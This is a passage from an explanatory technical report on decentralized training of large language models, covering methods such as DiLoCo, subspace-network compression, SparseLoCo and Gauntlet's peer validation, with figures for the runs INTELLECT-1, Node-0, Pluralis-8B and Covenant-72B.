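Epoch AI uses a round figure of 7 minutes per exchange, which means computing takes up 38/(38 + 7), or about 84%, of the time. Elsewhere, the technical report gives an average of about 10 minutes for global exchanges, which would lower the share to 79%. The average is probably higher because some exchanges took up to twice as long as the median.

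Even the lowest of these figures is good for nodes on three continents. If they had synchronized after every step, at 469 seconds each time, they would have spent 13 hours communicating for every 38 minutes of computing.

The run also continued through most changes in membership. The exception was when 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, and the team chose to go back to a saved copy of the model.

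On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from 2023 that also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3, below LLaMA-7B's 78.2 and LLaMA-13B's 81.1. These models differ in their training data as well as their training method, so the scores can't show how much DiLoCo reduced the model's quality. Measuring that would require training a second copy of INTELLECT-1 in a single data center. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's overall ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time that used a similar amount of computation.

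Only whitelisted participants could join INTELLECT-1, and all the nodes communicated through a shared private network. The 30 contributors included companies such as Hugging Face and individuals, some listed in the technical report only by their online names, but even the individuals provided H100 nodes. PRIME protects a run against machines that crash or disconnect, but the technical report describes no comparable protection against participants who send false results. INTELLECT-1 showed that a group of trusted contributors can train a fairly large model across continents on data-center chips, but it didn't test the method on home computers or with strangers.

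### Streaming DiLoCo: sending while computing

In INTELLECT-1, the GPUs sat idle during every exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the algorithm in three ways to avoid this.

First, they divide the model into fragments and exchange them at different times. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, the nodes might exchange the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The total traffic is the same, but each exchange is half the size.

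Second, the nodes keep training while they exchange a fragment. When the averaged pseudo-gradient arrives a few steps later, each node applies the outer optimizer to the fragment's last shared version. It then blends the result with its own version, which has changed in the meantime.

Third, they send only 4 bits per number, one for the sign and three for the approximate size. The nodes add the numbers at 32 bits, as in PRIME. The researchers saw no loss of quality from the compression in models with billions of parameters.

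A simulation estimated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), while data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbps respectively. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly grows with the model because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending data. The simulation ignored the speed of connections within each data center. The actual training experiments used two copies of models with up to 4 billion parameters.

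The changes depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without the fragments and found almost no gain in computing time on slow connections. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way also failed, after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

INTELLECT-1's figures help explain the small gain. Its steps took about 23 seconds each, so the recommended maximum overlap of five steps would hide less than 2 minutes of a 7-minute exchange. If the model were divided into ten fragments, each exchange would take about 42 seconds and fit easily within those five steps.

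### What more nodes cost

DiLoCo uses computation less efficiently as the number of nodes grows. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) examines DiLoCo's scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from factors such as its size. From the paper's results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A run of 6 × 10²² FLOP across eight nodes would then produce a model about as good as one trained with 4 × 10²² FLOP on a single node.

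Epoch AI's figure is consistent with the 2023 experiment, even though eight DiLoCo nodes beat data parallelism there. The data-parallel run in that comparison used a batch eight times the normal size, which also uses computation inefficiently. When a single node used the same computation to take more steps, it did better than DiLoCo.

A loss of a third is tolerable if the alternative is not training the model, but a company with a large data center has little reason to accept it. The loss would also grow in a network of thousands of nodes, though nobody has measured it at that scale.

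### Decoupled DiLoCo: training without waiting

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every node to keep pace with the others, so one slow or broken node can hold up the run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reduces these delays by replacing the exact average with an approximate one, which nodes can compute even when some messages are late or lost. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that removes the waiting altogether.

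The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared version and runs on ordinary processors without AI chips. In the experiments, the researchers split the model into 24 fragments and synchronized one at each step:

1. Each learner trains continuously and reports to the syncer how many steps and tokens it has completed.
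2. The syncer waits until at least one learner has reported, then waits a little longer for others. Each fragment has two steps' worth of time to make its trip, and this grace period uses up part of whatever time is left over.
3. The syncer collects the current fragment from the learners that have reported and gives more weight to those that have done more work. A learner that processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps counts four times as much.
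4. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment back. The learners replace their own version when it arrives, without having stopped.

If a learner fails, the syncer leaves it out and the others carry on. After a short interruption, the learner catches up through the normal updates. After a longer one, it copies the model from another learner, which continues training during the transfer. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, had to pause when a node joined.

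The researchers also changed how the syncer averages the learners' pseudo-gradients. They found that these point in almost unrelated directions, so a simple average is much shorter than any of them, only about a quarter of the typical length with 16 learners. The new method averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps each update about the same size however many learners take part. This considerably improved the results with 16 learners.

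#### Failures, bandwidth and mixed chips

The researchers tested the system on a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work. With data parallelism, the figure was 58% when training could continue on fewer chips after a failure and 27% when it couldn't. Google's announcement, Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, shows only the 27%, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be against a modern system.

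The simulated failures didn't noticeably harm the model. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with these failures averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for data parallelism without failures. In a separate comparison without failures, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images, against 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism.

These results are more encouraging than the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI calculated. But the comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters and mostly use eight learners, so they provide little evidence about a network with hundreds of participants.

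Decoupled DiLoCo also needs much less bandwidth than data parallelism. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps across eight data centers. In the simulation, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 198 Gbps with data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo at 4 bits per number. Using 4 bits increased the model's error by only 0.09%, but 2 bits increased it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%.

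The team then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data center. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning to use data parallelism would reserve more bandwidth.

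Finally, they combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, v6e and v5p according to Douillard, with four learners on each. The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation. The table shows why the grace period matters:

| Syncer's rule | Useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
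| Wait for one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, plus a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Volunteers' machines differ far more than this. By Snewin's estimates, an RTX 3090 is roughly five times as fast as a T4. Google also owned every machine in these tests and controlled the syncer, so the tests are examples of multi-site training. A volunteer project could adopt the practice of never waiting for slow machines, but it would need to decide who runs the syncer and whether to trust the learners' reports.

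### Why DiLoCo alone doesn't suit home cards

Every DiLoCo node has to hold the whole model, which for INTELLECT-1 takes 160 GB, ten times the memory of a 16 GB gaming card. INTELLECT-1's nodes could hold it because each combined the memory of eight H100s, but a household with one graphics card can't do this. Several households couldn't form a node together either, because the parts of a node have to communicate at every step.

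DiLoCo needs more memory than ordinary data parallelism because each node also has to keep the last shared version of the model and the outer optimizer's momentum. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at 66% of the memory used by the parameters and Adam's statistics. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data outside the GPU and load one fragment at a time, which reduces the extra GPU memory to about 2% for a model with 100 billion parameters.

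PRIME also moves the extra data (the shared parameters, the outer optimizer's data and the pseudo-gradients) to the computer's main memory. At 4 bytes per number, this data takes up 120 GB for INTELLECT-1. Jaghouar and colleagues consider this acceptable because GPU servers usually have plenty of main memory, but few home computers have that much.

Bandwidth is less of an obstacle. At 60 Mbps, exchanging INTELLECT-1's pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per number would take about 44 minutes. That is longer than its nodes spent computing between exchanges, but a home card would take far longer to compute the same steps. A project could also exchange less often or compress further, as SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, does by sending only a small part of each pseudo-gradient. These methods don't shrink the model itself, so training a large one on gaming cards requires splitting it between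 them.

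## Node-0: a 7.5-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards

In its Node-0 run of September 2025, Pluralis Research split a 7.5-billion-parameter language model across graphics cards that members of the public connected over the internet. Training a full copy of the model takes about 120 GB of memory, but each of its 32 layers needs only about 3 GB, plus room for activations. A card with 16 GB was therefore enough to join, according to the project's README, *node0*.

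Splitting the model forces activations to cross slow connections throughout training. *A Third Path*, a Pluralis blog post about the company's plans, called the view that such training could work "an extremely non-consensus position".

### Workers and trainers

Node-0 follows SWARM's design, in which workers with GPUs each hold the layers of one pipeline stage and trainers route the text between them.

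A trainer relays activations from one worker to the next, then relays their gradients in reverse order. It holds no part of the model. Snewin compares it to a standard training script with a set of network addresses in place of the model.

As in SWARM, faster workers get more work, which reduces the effect of stragglers. At the middle of Snewin's estimates, a T4 takes 0.3 seconds per batch and an RTX 3090 takes 0.055 seconds. If a stage has one of each and splits 100 batches evenly, the RTX 3090 finishes in under 3 seconds and then waits for the T4, which takes 15. If the RTX 3090 gets 85 batches and the T4 gets 15, both finish in under 5 seconds.

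### The size of the activations

For each token, the model's activations consist of 4,096 numbers. A sequence of 4,096 tokens at 4 bytes per number therefore produces

4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 67 MB, or 537 megabits

at every boundary between stages. (Snewin gives a slightly higher figure, 563 megabits.) At 100 Mbps, sending this takes 5.4 seconds, about a hundred times as long as an RTX 3090 needs for the computation.

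With activations a hundred times smaller, each transfer would take about 0.05 seconds, roughly as long as the computation. A worker could then receive one portion while it processes another, so the card would rarely be idle.

### Subspace networks

Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, achieved this hundredfold reduction by restricting what each layer can add to the activations. Every layer of a language model adds its output to the activations it receives. After *l* layers, the activations for a token are

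*X*ₗ = *X*₀ + *A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₗ

where *X*₀ is the token's starting values and each *A* is what one layer added. The starting values depend only on the token and its position in the text, so the receiving machine can look them up. Only the sum of the additions has to cross the network.

In an ordinary model, that sum can point in any direction, so describing it takes all 4,096 numbers. Ramasinghe and colleagues force every layer to build its additions from the same small set of directions, which define a subspace. The sum then stays within that subspace, so a machine can describe it with one number per direction.

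For example, suppose a token has only four values, which start at (3, 1, 4, 2), and the layers can add only multiples of (1, 2, 0, 1). The first layer adds twice this direction and the second subtracts half of it, so together they add 1.5 times the direction. The activations become (4.5, 4, 4, 3.5), but the machine sends only the number 1.5. The next machine looks up the starting values, adds 1.5 × (1, 2, 0, 1) and gets exactly the same activations. The real method used 40 directions instead of one, so the machine sent 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096.

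In the backward pass, the sender similarly drops any part of the gradient that lies outside the subspace. The earlier layers can't move the activations in those directions, so dropping that part doesn't change their updates.

#### In what sense it is lossless

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless because the receiver recovers the activations exactly. Ordinary compression introduces a small error at each boundary, which the next layers process along with the data. The paper proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In a test at 100-fold compression, a model failed to train when the machines sent only the largest values or a low-rank approximation. Rounding can't reach 100-fold, since cutting 16 bits to 1 compresses the data only 16-fold.

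However, "lossless" describes only the transfer. The restriction changes the model, which could learn less as a result. Confining the starting values to the subspace as well made the model worse, so the researchers kept a fixed, unrestricted part for each token, which every machine stores. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later Pluralis run, describes a model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters. Without the restriction, a model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

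Why doesn't this do more harm? Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the relevant parts of ordinary models drift towards a small number of directions during training without any restriction. Their method also adjusts the shared directions every 500 steps to follow the gradients. They tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model split between eight A10G cards, with simulated connection speeds:

| Connection | Compression | Tokens per second | Perplexity after 12 hours |
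|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Mbps | none | 36 | 601.84 |
| 80 Mbps | 100-fold | 592 | 23.01 |
| 100 Gbps | none | 603 | 23.08 |

A smaller model with 640 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 12.53 with the restriction and 12.61 without it. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model over real connections of 60 to 350 Mbps, using 64 L4 cards in cloud servers across four regions. It trained as fast as it did on servers in a single region with links of at least 16 Gbps, while the same setup without compression was 13 times slower.

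These results are strong on speed, but the evidence on quality is thinner because the long comparison used a small model. Developers also have to build the restriction into a model before training starts. Pluralis lists a later method that adapts existing open models without changing their design, and reports over 40 times the speed of uncompressed training at about 200 Mbps.

#### A conflict with normalization

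Using subspace networks in Node-0 caused an unexpected problem. In early experiments, the model recovered slowly from sudden jumps in its error. Pluralis fixed this by rearranging the normalization steps, which keep activations at a stable size, but the change broke the compression.

The reason is that normalization now came last in each layer and multiplied each value by its own trained scale. In the four-value example, a scale that tripled the second value would turn (1, 2, 0, 1) into (1, 6, 0, 1), which is no longer a multiple of the allowed direction. Pluralis solved the problem by fixing all the scales to the same constant. Snewin reports that this had little or no effect on training in centralized tests.

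### How an averaging round fails

On home connections, the averaging of gradients within a stage often goes wrong. Snewin describes a typical failure with four workers, A, B, C and D:

1. A, B and C compute gradients until they have together processed the target amount of text.
2. They form a group, and each takes responsibility for averaging a third of the gradient.
3. D joins the stage too late to be part of the group.
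4. B disconnects during the averaging, so nobody averages its third. A and C keep their own values for that part.
5. A and C update their layers with gradients that partly differ. D, which missed the round, updates with its own gradient and out-of-date parameters.

The table shows the effect with one number for each third of the gradient:

| | A's third | B's third | C's third |
|---|---|---|---|
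| A's gradient | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B's gradient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C's gradient | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Average if nobody fails | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| What A uses after B fails | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| What C uses after B fails | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A and C started with identical layers, but after this update they no longer match. Snewin calls this weight drift. Trainers send successive portions of text to different workers on a stage, so if the workers' copies of the layers differ too much, the next stage receives inconsistent activations and the model learns more slowly.

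Pluralis let training continue after partial rounds and looked for ways to limit the drift. Failures were so common during the run that training would hardly have progressed if the company had repeated every failed round. Some workers averaged with only 10% of their peers.

### Keeping the copies together

#### Smaller gradients with PowerSGD

The gradient for a single layer of Node-0 is about 800 MB, which would take 64 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. Pluralis used a compression method called PowerSGD to make it 64 times smaller, reducing it to 12.5 MB, which takes 1 second to send.

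PowerSGD treats the gradient for each block of parameters as a table of numbers, *G*, and approximates it as the product of two much thinner tables:

*G* ≈ *P* × *Q*ᵀ

If *G* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *P* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *Q* has *n* rows and *r* columns. The nodes then send (*m* + *n*) × *r* numbers instead of *m* × *n*. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, setting *r* to 32 reduces the count from 16.8 million to 262,144, the same 64-fold compression as in Node-0.

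To find the thin tables, each worker multiplies its gradient by the *Q* from the previous step to get a new *P*. The workers average their *P*s and make the columns of the result orthogonal. Each worker then uses this to compute a new *Q*, and they average those too, so no worker has to send its full gradient.

The approximation leaves out part of the gradient at every step. Each worker therefore keeps a record, *E*, of what it has left out so far and adds it to the next gradient before compressing:

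new *E* = (*E* + *G*) − compressed(*E* + *G*)

Workers keep a record of what each step leaves out so they can still send anything important later. In Hivemind's version, however, workers updated this record even when averaging had failed, which corrupted it. Pluralis added a backup copy that changes only after the workers have successfully averaged both *P* and *Q*.

#### Averaging some of the parameters

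PowerSGD makes the exchanges smaller but can't bring copies back together once they have drifted apart. Pluralis used SPARTA (sparse parameter averaging) to do that. In each round, the workers on a stage choose the same small random share of their parameters and replace each one with its average across the group. Later rounds average different parameters.

Node-0's workers did this after every five gradient steps. With a share of 5%, the example Avraham and colleagues use, a round would involve about 40 MB per layer. The workers didn't average Adam's running statistics, which Snewin considers less sensitive to drift. Averaging them would have added traffic.

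#### Limits for newcomers and failing workers

A newcomer had to download 2.4 GB for each layer, which takes more than 3 minutes at 100 Mbps. Other workers sent this data only during the first 10% of a training step, to keep the connection free for averaging later in the step. If the newcomer was no more than five steps behind when the download finished, it could start work, and SPARTA gradually corrected the difference. Otherwise it had to start the download again, so a household with a slow connection might never have been able to join.

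Pluralis also removed workers that failed two averaging rounds in a row. Later experiments suggest this is sensible. Avraham and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters and found that quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of workers took part in averaging, and that it recovered fully once the system removed the failing workers.

### Training without a view of the whole model

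No machine in Node-0 held the complete model, which complicated some routine tasks, such as gradient clipping. Clipping shrinks unusually large gradients so that a single bad batch can't ruin the model, and it normally requires the combined size of all the gradients. Pluralis instead gave each stage its own limit of 1/√*S*, where *S* is the number of stages. With 25 stages, the limit would be 0.2. The last stage had a limit five times as high. Snewin reports that these limits made no difference to training in centralized tests.

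Saving the model was also difficult. Each stage advanced at its own pace, so step 1,000 on one stage didn't correspond to step 1,000 on another. Pluralis therefore saved all the stages at the same clock time, which captured the combination of layers running at that moment.

### The 2025 run

The run lasted more than three weeks and trained the model on 36 billion tokens of educational web text. Over 1,700 GPUs took part, and Snewin counts 303 active participants, many with less than 100 Mbps of bandwidth. That averages more than five cards each, which suggests that some participants had small server farms or rented machines. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the company's runs in general as combining consumer GPUs at home with machines from cloud providers and GPU marketplaces.

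By the usual rule, the training compute was

6 × 7.5 billion × 36 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about a thirty-seventh of INTELLECT-1's. Spread over three weeks, this comes to about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which 25 RTX 3090s could match if they ran constantly at their peak 32-bit speed. The comparison is rough, since no card reaches its peak in practice and the 1,700 were never all connected at once. Still, most of the computing power that participants brought to the run probably went unused.

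The model's training loss, the standard measure of its prediction error, fell to 2.75, equivalent to a perplexity of about 15.6. Snewin states that the loss tracked that of a centralized baseline. The run was mainly a test of the system and ended well before the model had learned what it could. The model was trained on fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, while a common guideline recommends about 20.

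All these figures come from Pluralis, and Snewin gives no standard test scores for comparing the model with others. According to Snewin, a group outside Pluralis has reproduced subspace networks in a 1-billion-parameter model. The reproduction supports the compression method but doesn't confirm the results of the run.

### Later Pluralis runs

In a test from May 14 to June 23, 2026, Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. The training used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about 19 times as much as Node-0 and half as much as INTELLECT-1.

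#### Exchanging parameters instead of gradients

The most important change was that workers stopped exchanging gradients and averaged their parameters instead. PowerSGD had made the gradient exchanges small, but workers still had to stop for one before every update, because a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it. Parameters change slowly, so an average of them is still useful a few steps later.

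In Pluralis-8B, each worker updated its layers with its own gradients. Every 20 steps, the workers on a stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, which covered all the parameters once every 400 steps. When the average arrived, each worker applied only the difference between it and the value that the worker had sent:

new value = current value + (average − value sent)

Suppose a worker sends a parameter value of 10 and the group's average is 9. By the time the average arrives, training has moved the worker's own value to 10.4. The worker subtracts 1, the difference between the value it sent and the average, and gets 9.4. Copying the average would have discarded the 0.4 change made in the meantime.

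Newcomers waited longer than in Node-0. A newcomer's computer first took in averages for 400 steps without contributing, then processed text for another 100 steps before its results counted. At the run's usual speed, this took about 7 hours, which would leave someone who lends a gaming computer overnight little time to contribute.

#### Results and hardware

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at least eight times Node-0's average. Per unit of computing power, it was 63% as fast as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. The final training loss was 2.41. A centralized comparison run had a slightly lower loss but covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used subspace networks and sparse averaging, so the difference in loss shows the effect of unreliable machines but not of the methods themselves.

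Pluralis-8B was also further from a typical home setup than Node-0. Contributors needed at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of 200 Mbps. Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55% used RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards, and the rest used workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card. The median node had 504 GB of main memory and downloaded at 703 Mbps. A machine with that much memory is almost certainly a server, even if it contains a gaming card.

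The run also depended on Pluralis. Its own machines handled the first and last stages, which accounted for 30% of the total computing power, and it kept four more on each of the five stages in between. Only these machines computed averages, because a contributor disconnecting at the wrong moment would have spoiled the round for everyone. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

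The run had room for about 60 contributors at a time, fewer than wanted to join, and only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that tried ever got in. Adding machines doesn't always help, because the more copies a stage has, the harder it is to keep them in agreement. The last stage limited the speed of the whole run, but Pluralis chose not to expand it because the extra drift between copies would have outweighed the gain in speed.

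Pluralis-13B followed in September 2026 and trained on 62.4 billion tokens. Pluralis describes it as a test of a new design in which workers send activations directly to each other instead of through trainers.

### SPES: dividing the model by experts

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPES, a method that addresses the memory problem without a pipeline but works only for mixture-of-experts models. Each node trains some of the model's small expert networks, along with the parts that all tokens use.

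A round of training has three steps:

1. Every node receives the full model from a central server.
2. It trains on its own text for a number of steps, 50 in one test, and updates only its assigned experts and the shared parts.
3. It sends the updated parts back. The server averages the shared parts and copies each expert from the node that trained it.

A node still stores the whole model, but it keeps gradients and Adam's statistics only for the parts it trains. The number of values in memory is therefore

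all parameters + 3 × trained parameters

compared with 4 × all parameters for ordinary training. For a model with 2 billion parameters and 16 nodes, measured memory use fell from 55 GB per card with DiLoCo to 35 GB.

The weakness is that experts learn from less text, because an expert learns nothing from tokens sent by nodes that aren't training it. To compensate, the server compares the experts every 300 steps early in training and moves each one slightly towards the four most similar to it. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score across eight tests from 48.99 to 50.95.

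The same model scored 50.02 with centralized training and 49.79 with DiLoCo. Nearly three quarters of SPES's lead over centralized training comes from BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, so it is safer to conclude that the three methods performed about equally well.

Zhang and colleagues then trained two larger models. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens, using four nodes with eight A800 data-center chips each. For the 9-billion-parameter model, they made eight copies of part of an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B, to serve as experts and continued training on 400 billion tokens. The table compares them with MoE++, a centrally trained model that used 1 trillion tokens, and with Qwen3-1.7B:

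| Test | SPES 7B | MoE++ 7B | SPES 9B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 89.9 | 89.7 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 75.6 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 44.8 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 52.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.7 | 64.9 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| ARC, easy (school science) | 72.1 | 66.9 | 81.5 | 73.7 |
| ARC, challenge | 43.8 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 55.1 |

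The 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as MoE++ after training on half as much text. The 9-billion-parameter model's scores are weaker evidence for SPES because much of its ability came from Qwen3-1.7B, which still scored higher on three of the six tests.

None of these experiments used home computers. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on 16 L40S cards, each with 48 GB of memory. Zhang and colleagues say this run took place over the internet, but the nodes had 17 Gbps Ethernet links, about 280 times as fast as a 60 Mbps home upload. The nodes for the 7-billion-parameter model had 13 Gbps links, and each uploaded 9.8 GB per round, compared with 28.6 GB for DiLoCo. At 60 Mbps, uploading 9.8 GB would take about 22 minutes.

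SPES also can't reduce memory use as far as a pipeline can. With more nodes, each one trains fewer experts but still stores the full model. At 4 bytes per number, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 29 GB before training begins, too much for a 24 GB gaming card unless it stores the numbers at lower precision.

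## Covenant-72B: a large model trained by peers nobody vetted

INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors, and Node-0 was open to the public but had weak protection against cheating. The startup Covenant AI set out to train a much larger language model, the 72.7-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, with contributors it knew nothing about. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run and earn cryptocurrency for useful work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the run in *Covenant-72B* as the largest decentralized one to date.

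As in INTELLECT-1, every node held a full copy of the model and trained it separately between exchanges. Covenant AI added SparseLoCo, which makes each exchange much smaller, and Gauntlet, which selects the contributions to use.

### SparseLoCo: sending only the largest changes

DiLoCo's nodes exchange complete pseudo-gradients. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found a way to send only a small percentage of the values in each one. A round works like this:

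1. Each node takes *H* ordinary training steps from the shared model θ and computes its pseudo-gradient, Δ.
2. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, *e*, which starts at zero: *a* = β*e* + Δ. With β at 0.95, old leftovers slowly fade.
3. It selects the *k* largest values in each block of 4,096, ignoring their signs, and rounds them: *s* = Q(Top-*k*(*a*)).
4. It sends *s* and keeps the rest: new *e* = *a* − *s*.
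5. Every node averages the values that the nodes have sent and updates its model: new θ = θ − α × average(*s*), where α sets the size of the update.

Selecting a few values is called sparsification, and keeping the remainder for later is called error feedback. Node-0's PowerSGD compression keeps a similar record.

Suppose a block has only four values and the node may send one. If the pseudo-gradient is (0.5, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2), the node sends 0.5 and keeps (0, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2). If the next pseudo-gradient is the same, adding 95% of the leftovers gives (0.5, 0.195, −0.585, 0.39). The third value is now the largest in magnitude, so the node sends −0.585. The node therefore eventually sends small changes that keep pointing in the same direction.

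#### Why the outer momentum had to go

SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, although DiLoCo works poorly without it. Sarfi and colleagues first tried adding sparsification to ordinary DiLoCo, and the results got much worse as they sent fewer values. They suspect that momentum kept repeating the few large changes that were sent, until these dominated the updates.

Error feedback can replace momentum because it also carries information from earlier rounds. To test this, the researchers gave each node its own momentum record and removed the largest 25% of its entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo does with its leftovers. The final loss was 2.761, almost the same as DiLoCo's 2.760. Without outer momentum, the loss was 2.868.

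This also explains why sending more can make the model worse. A node that sends nearly everything has almost no leftovers, so it loses the benefit of momentum. The best share to send depends on how often the nodes exchange results.

The next table compares the methods on a model with 512 million parameters, trained by eight nodes on 10 billion tokens. Multiplying the size of a message by the number of exchanges gives the total:

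| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total per node | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At 3.12%, SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism with about a thousandth of the traffic. But with exchanges every 50 steps, its best loss still rose from 2.78 with 8 nodes to 2.88 with 32, while DiLoCo's rose from 2.81 to 2.93.

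Covenant-72B's nodes sent 1.56% of the values every 30 steps, a less favorable setting than the best one in this table. In tests with 16 nodes, sending that share gave a slightly lower loss than DiLoCo with exchanges every 15 steps (2.76 against 2.77), but a higher loss with exchanges every 50 steps (2.92 against 2.87). SparseLoCo clearly made the exchanges small enough for the large run, but the small experiments don't establish that it beat DiLoCo on quality there.

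#### The compression arithmetic

Covenant-72B's nodes sent 64 values from each block of 4,096. Each value took 12 bits for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096) and 2 bits for its size. Two bits allow only four different sizes, but in the small tests the loss was the same as with 32 bits. Training failed with 1 bit, giving a loss of 4.79.

A compressed block therefore takes

64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

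compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits for the full block, a 146-fold reduction. The model has about 17.8 million blocks, so each node uploads about 2 GB per round instead of 291 GB. Since the nodes exchange results only every 30 steps, their uploads are about 4,400 times smaller than if they sent full 32-bit gradients at every step. INTELLECT-1's reduction was 400-fold.

Positions take up most of each message. A better code could in theory cut the 12 bits for each position to about 7.4, but Lidin and colleagues found that approaching this limit slowed the system too much.

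Downloads are larger because nodes select different positions, so each node has to download every other node's message and do the averaging itself. Each node downloads about 38 GB per round in a group of 20, and would download nearly 400 GB in a group of 200. In an all-reduce, by contrast, the traffic per node hardly grows with the size of the group.

### Gauntlet: paying for contributions that help

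*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that avoids redoing every participant's work, which would take too much computation. A machine called a validator tests whether a contribution improves the model, without checking how the participant produced it. Participants can change the training method if they find a better one.

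The validator measures the model's loss, *L*, on a small sample of text, *D*, before and after applying one peer's pseudo-gradient:

LossScore = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − εΔ, *D*)

ε is a small number that keeps the test step short, because a single peer's pseudo-gradient is noisier than the average. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. Random numbers would probably raise the loss or leave it about the same, so a peer that sends them gets a poor score. The test needs only forward passes, so it takes much less compute than training.

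A peer's score varies a lot from round to round, even when the peer changes nothing, and the validator has time to test only some of the peers. It therefore ranks those it tests and updates a long-term rating for each, using a system designed for multiplayer games.

#### Catching copies

Everyone can see all the pseudo-gradients, so a peer could avoid training by uploading someone else's. A peer could also register several times and submit the same work under each name.

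To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each peer particular text to train on in each round. The validator then calculates the LossScore twice, on the assigned text and on other text. An honest peer's contribution should lower the loss more on the text it has just trained on. If the contribution lowers the loss by 0.004 on the assigned text and 0.002 on the other text, the peer gets +1 for that round. If it lowers the loss more on the other text, the peer gets −1.

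A peer's final score is its rating multiplied by a running average of these results. A copied pseudo-gradient comes from someone else's assigned text, so it should do no better on the copier's assigned text than on other text. The copier's +1s and −1s therefore roughly cancel out over time, and its final score falls towards zero even if the copied work is useful.

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger number of peers for missing or late uploads, the wrong format, and models that are out of sync with the shared one. In the 2025 version, each failure cut the peer's running average by a quarter, so four in a row reduced it to about a third of its starting value.

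#### Limiting any one peer

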